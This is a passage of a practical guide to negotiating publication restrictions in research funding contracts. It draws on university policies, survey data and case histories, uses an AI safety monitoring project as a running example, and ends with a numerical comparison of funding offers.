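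Limits on publication can also appear under other headings, such as ownership. COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008) mentions a contract under which NASA expected to own software a university was writing. The university could have published a paper about the software but not the software itself. Such a term would matter to a safety team whose main result is a program for monitoring AI agents. Stanford University's *Openness in Research Checklist* tells staff to look for restrictions in calls for proposals, award notices and nondisclosure agreements as well as in the contract.

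Researchers should read the contract themselves, because their university may not object to restrictive terms. *Suppression clauses in university health research* (Kypri, 2015) describes an Australian state agency's offer of less than A$50,000 for a pilot study of alcohol screening in a hospital. The draft contract would have let the agency forbid publication, own all the intellectual property and end the project at any time without notice. The university's legal office called it "a nice clear contract" and asked whether Kypri wanted any changes.

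### Asking for specific changes

A group whose draft contains an approval clause should ask for four changes:

- **Review instead of approval:** the funder gives up its veto.
- **A deadline:** if the funder has not replied by a fixed date, the researchers may go ahead.
- **Stated grounds:** the funder may object only to certain kinds of information and must point to the passages.
- **An appeal:** a named senior official, not the programme manager, hears disputes.

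A clause with all four might read: "The researchers will send the funder each paper 30 days before submission. Within that time the funder may ask them in writing to remove classified information, or confidential information it supplied, and will identify the sentences. If the researchers disagree, [named official] will give an opinion within 10 working days. If the funder does not reply in time, the researchers may publish. The researchers make the final decision, except where the law forbids disclosure."

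Universities have negotiated looser limits on publication. In August 2001 the US Army Research Laboratory began requiring its grantees to get approval before publishing, but after universities protested, it asked only to review papers in advance (Cass, 2003, *Researchers worry that fear of terrorism could muzzle science*, Associated Press). According to the AAU/COGR Task Force, some universities persuaded the Pentagon to drop its standard disclosure clause and accepted 30 days for review and comment instead. Harvard University gives sponsors 30 days to review a paper, and another 30 when necessary, after which publication goes ahead. Stanford lets outsiders check a paper for confidential information they supplied, but they must identify the sentences they object to.

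A deadline for officials to object to publication gives a university little protection if the award doesn't state the grounds on which they can object. One State Department grant required 45 days' notice of certain findings that might harm the public or the agency, and let the university publish if officials didn't object within that time. But the grant defined confidential information so broadly that officials might have been able to object to almost any conclusion. The university negotiated a change. It had a good argument, because a federal court had ruled almost identical wording unconstitutional in 1991, in a case brought by Stanford.

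There is less evidence on appeals, but the task force found that programme officers, who manage the research rather than the contract, had been essential to reaching some agreements. A group stuck in talks with a contracts office should therefore bring in the programme officer who wanted the research.

The two surveys behind the American reports give a rough idea of how often universities succeed. In each survey, the same 20 universities spent about six months recording clauses that restricted publication, foreign researchers or access to results.

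| Outcome | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| University negotiated different wording | 60 | 84 |
| University accepted the clause as proposed | 40 | 38 |
| University refused the award | 15 | 16 |
| Talks unfinished | 23 | 42 |
| Total | 138 | 180 |

According to COGR and AAU, in 2007 the universities won new wording in about three-fifths of the cases they settled, and reaching terms took 67 days on average. These figures are old and come from associations that campaign against such clauses, but they show that asking for changes is normal and often works. Most of the universities were large enough to turn down a contract, so a nonprofit with a dozen staff should expect to succeed less often.

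Kypri's agency first said some terms were non-negotiable and that the researchers could give up the grant if they disliked them. Months later it accepted joint ownership, replaced approval with 28 days' notice and deleted the termination clause, which it said someone had left in from another contract. Kypri could hold out because nobody's salary depended on the money. Other researchers have had less success with termination clauses. *Government-funded Health Research Contracts in Australia* (Ries and Kypri, 2018) examined contract documents for 35 projects. Every one contained a clause giving the government control over publication, ownership or termination, and negotiators rarely removed the government's right to end the contract without cause.

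A group that depends on government contracts has less bargaining power. In the Otago Daily Times' *Publish and be damned*, a former director of a New Zealand injury research unit recalled officials pointing out during negotiations that they could buy the work elsewhere. UK AISI has told applicants that its agreement is typically not negotiable. Asking for changes still has little downside, particularly to correct obvious drafting errors in a template.

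### Splitting the project

If the funder will not give up its veto, the group can try to limit it to part of the work. Suppose five researchers are building a monitor that detects deceptive behaviour by AI agents, and a government offers to let them test it on an unreleased model. Three of them could design the monitor and test it on public models under an agreement with no publication limits. The other two could test it on the unreleased model under a second agreement, using the government's computers.

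Stanford University's policy *Openness in Research* (1969), still in force in revised form, contains a useful test for such a split. Stanford lets some members of a team use controlled information only if it is peripheral to the project. Colleagues who are not allowed to see it must still be able to take part in all the intellectually significant work, and the restrictions can cover only a trivial part of the research process. The monitoring project would pass if researchers could develop and evaluate the method using only the public models, but not if the monitor worked only on the secret model.

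Each part of a split award needs its own agreement, staff and computers, which can be expensive. COGR and AAU mention two universities whose projects required export-controlled military software. Both had to write plans to restrict access, and one also had to set up special computing facilities.

Splitting an award often fails because the restriction covers too much. The AAU/COGR Task Force gives the example of a company with Army money that hires university engineers to help develop vehicle components. The company supplies controlled data, but the contract requires approval for all "information developed under this contract", which includes the engineers' own results. The British professor in charge and several foreign students would then need export licences to work on the project. Limiting the clause to information the company supplied would let the engineers publish their results, though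 the company's data would stay controlled.

Staff who do both the classified and unclassified work also cause problems. MIT's committee warned that an unclassified paper often needs government review because one of its authors does classified research. It also thought that a student working near a secret project was more likely to have a thesis classified halfway through. In the monitoring example, the two researchers with access might learn that the monitor fails to detect a certain trick. They could not tell the other three, who might spend months improving the wrong part.

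A funder may also add restrictions after work has begun. One university had worked for a year on a DARPA subcontract when the company leading the project told it to label every paper as possibly containing export-controlled information. This requirement was not in its subcontract or in that of a second university on the project, and both universities protested. A group should ask for a term that requires its written agreement to any new restriction.

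MIT keeps classified research off its main campus but runs Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre in nearby Lexington. Lincoln had 3,884 staff and just over $1 billion in funding in 2018 (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2019). Professors can do the classified part of a project there and the rest on campus. The committee advised against storing even one classified document on campus, so that MIT could say without qualification that it held none. University of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* similarly requires researchers to use classified information off campus and to keep any related work on campus open.

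Even when military research was kept away from campus, people still disputed whether MIT should do it at all. After protests in 1969, MIT's governing body barred new work on weapons systems intended for deployment. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory but gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory, which became the independent Draper Laboratory in 1973. A small AI safety organisation could not afford a laboratory like these, but it might be able to use a government's secure rooms for a few weeks of testing.

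### When to refuse

Some universities have made this decision for their researchers. Harvard University's *Openness in Research Policy* (2014) rules out classified research and any term that gives a sponsor approval over publications. Stanford bars research that requires secrecy and normally limits delays for a sponsor's review to 90 days. It also forbids students to begin a thesis that has a substantial chance of becoming secret. MIT's *Research Policy and Research Support* allows restrictive clauses only in rare instances. The provost can approve exceptions, but the 2002 committee found that nobody had received one since 1975.

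The committee's main reason was that other researchers must be able to repeat an experiment. It held that results published without their methods are not science. It also thought that classified work would divide the campus into two classes of people, and that department heads would need clearances to evaluate their own staff. MIT refused contracts that required a check for "sensitive" information, because nobody had defined the word and a single official could have broadened its meaning.

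Refusal sometimes changes a funder's mind. In 1984 the Pentagon proposed contract terms that would have let its reviewers restrict some unclassified findings. The presidents of MIT, Caltech and Stanford told the White House that their universities would refuse such research, and a senior Pentagon official took their side. A year later President Reagan issued a directive protecting fundamental research. *Universities Balking at Federal Contract Secrecy Provisions* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2006) reported that MIT had turned down $6.9 million from the Army for a study of chemical agents, and that the Army had backed down.

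Universities sometimes give up the money rather than accept a sponsor's conditions. In 2002 the NSA insisted on screening any foreigners who worked on a $404,000 project at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and MIT gave up the project. Cornell rejected a Justice Department grant for a study of physical abuse of female students because officials wanted to approve the results, according to CAUT's *U.S. Seeks to Control Research*. Caltech, however, made an exception to its rules and let the Army review a professor's work on computer simulation, saying this was in the national interest.

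There is a case for being flexible about restricted awards. MIT's committee accepted that secret programmes can get worse if qualified outsiders never examine them, and the same applies to classified tests of AI models. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* permits restricted work that has academic merit and does not harm anyone's chance of promotion, provided the restricted results are a small part of the whole or the funder allows an open report. The University of California Academic Council's *Problematic Restrictive Clauses in Contracts, Grants and Gifts for Research* (2004) argued that no part of the university should refuse an award because of who is paying, though a group that accepts this principle can still refuse an award because of its terms.

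A group should refuse an award if the funder will not put its promises in writing, or if a student's degree depends on results the funder could suppress. It should also refuse to give the funder an unlimited veto over work whose main value is letting outsiders check a claim, such as an independent test of a government's own monitoring system. If the project would exclude a colleague because of nationality, the group should consider whether it could do the work properly without that person.

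### Telling readers about the restriction

Most papers name their funders, but a reader also needs to know whether the funder could have stopped the paper. *Stakeholder controls and conflicts in research funding and publication* lists subtler forms of control as well, including changes to wording, the addition or removal of authors, and a refusal to let researchers share data. A useful statement therefore describes both the funder's power and how it used that power:

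"The funder had the right to refuse publication. It reviewed this paper for 41 days and asked us to remove two prompts that defeated a model's safeguards. We removed them. It requested no other changes."

The group should get permission for such a statement before it signs, because a term like the Pentagon's disclosure clause could cover the statement. If the funder does not allow the second part, the group can still ask to publish the clause itself. Ries and Kypri would have governments publish their research contracts in full.

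Readers cannot learn about papers that never appeared from a statement in one that did. The group can partly solve this by publishing a list of its planned experiments at the start, so that readers can see which results are missing.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a team of five has two offers. A government offers £500,000 for 18 months, with a clause that gives officials 60 days to approve or refuse each paper. A donor offers £300,000 with no restrictions, which would pay for three of the five over the same period. If each paper takes £100,000 to produce, the government's money would fund five papers and the donor's would fund three.

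Count a paper published on time as one point and a refused paper as zero. Delay reduces the value of every paper that the government approves. The donor's grant is worth 3 points, and the government's is worth:

| Chance that officials refuse a paper | Delay costs nothing | Delay costs 10% of a paper's value | Delay costs 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
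| 40% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.25 |

A mathematical proof loses little of its value in 60 days, so the team could tolerate a refusal rate of almost 40% before the donor's offer became better. A paper about a flaw in a current model might lose a quarter of its value in that time, and the two offers would then be equal at a refusal rate of 20%.

No survey gives the refusal rate for AI safety research. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* surveyed health trial authors, and 18% of those who answered reported at least one attempt by a funder to suppress findings. Half did not answer, so the true figure could be anywhere from 9% to 59%. Surveys like this can count delays and pressure over wording as well as refusals, but this one would have missed any trial that its funder suppressed completely.

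An average also does not show which papers officials refuse. Suppose four of a project's five papers are worth one point each, and the fifth, which shows that a government monitoring system does not work, is worth four. If officials block only the fifth, the government's project earns 3.6 points after a 10% loss from delay. The donor's project, with the fifth paper and two others, earns 6. A low refusal rate therefore gives little reassurance to a team whose most valuable result would embarrass the funder.

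Needing government access can change which offer is better. If two of the donor's three papers were impossible without the government's unreleased model, the donor's grant would be worth only 1 point. With a 10% loss from delay and papers of equal value, the government's offer would then be better unless officials refused more than about 78% of papers.

Changing the clause from approval to review would remove the risk of refusal and leave only the delay, so the government's offer would be worth 4.5 points if delay reduced the work's value by 10%. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* likewise accepts a delay of up to 60 days but not a veto. If officials insisted on the veto, the team could ask them for £200,000 to cover only the tests that need the unreleased model, and take the donor's £300,000 for the rest. Together, the two awards would still pay for five people. At a 20% refusal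 rate and a 10% loss from delay, they would be worth about 4.4 points, before subtracting the cost of separate computers, compared with 3.6 for the government's original offer.
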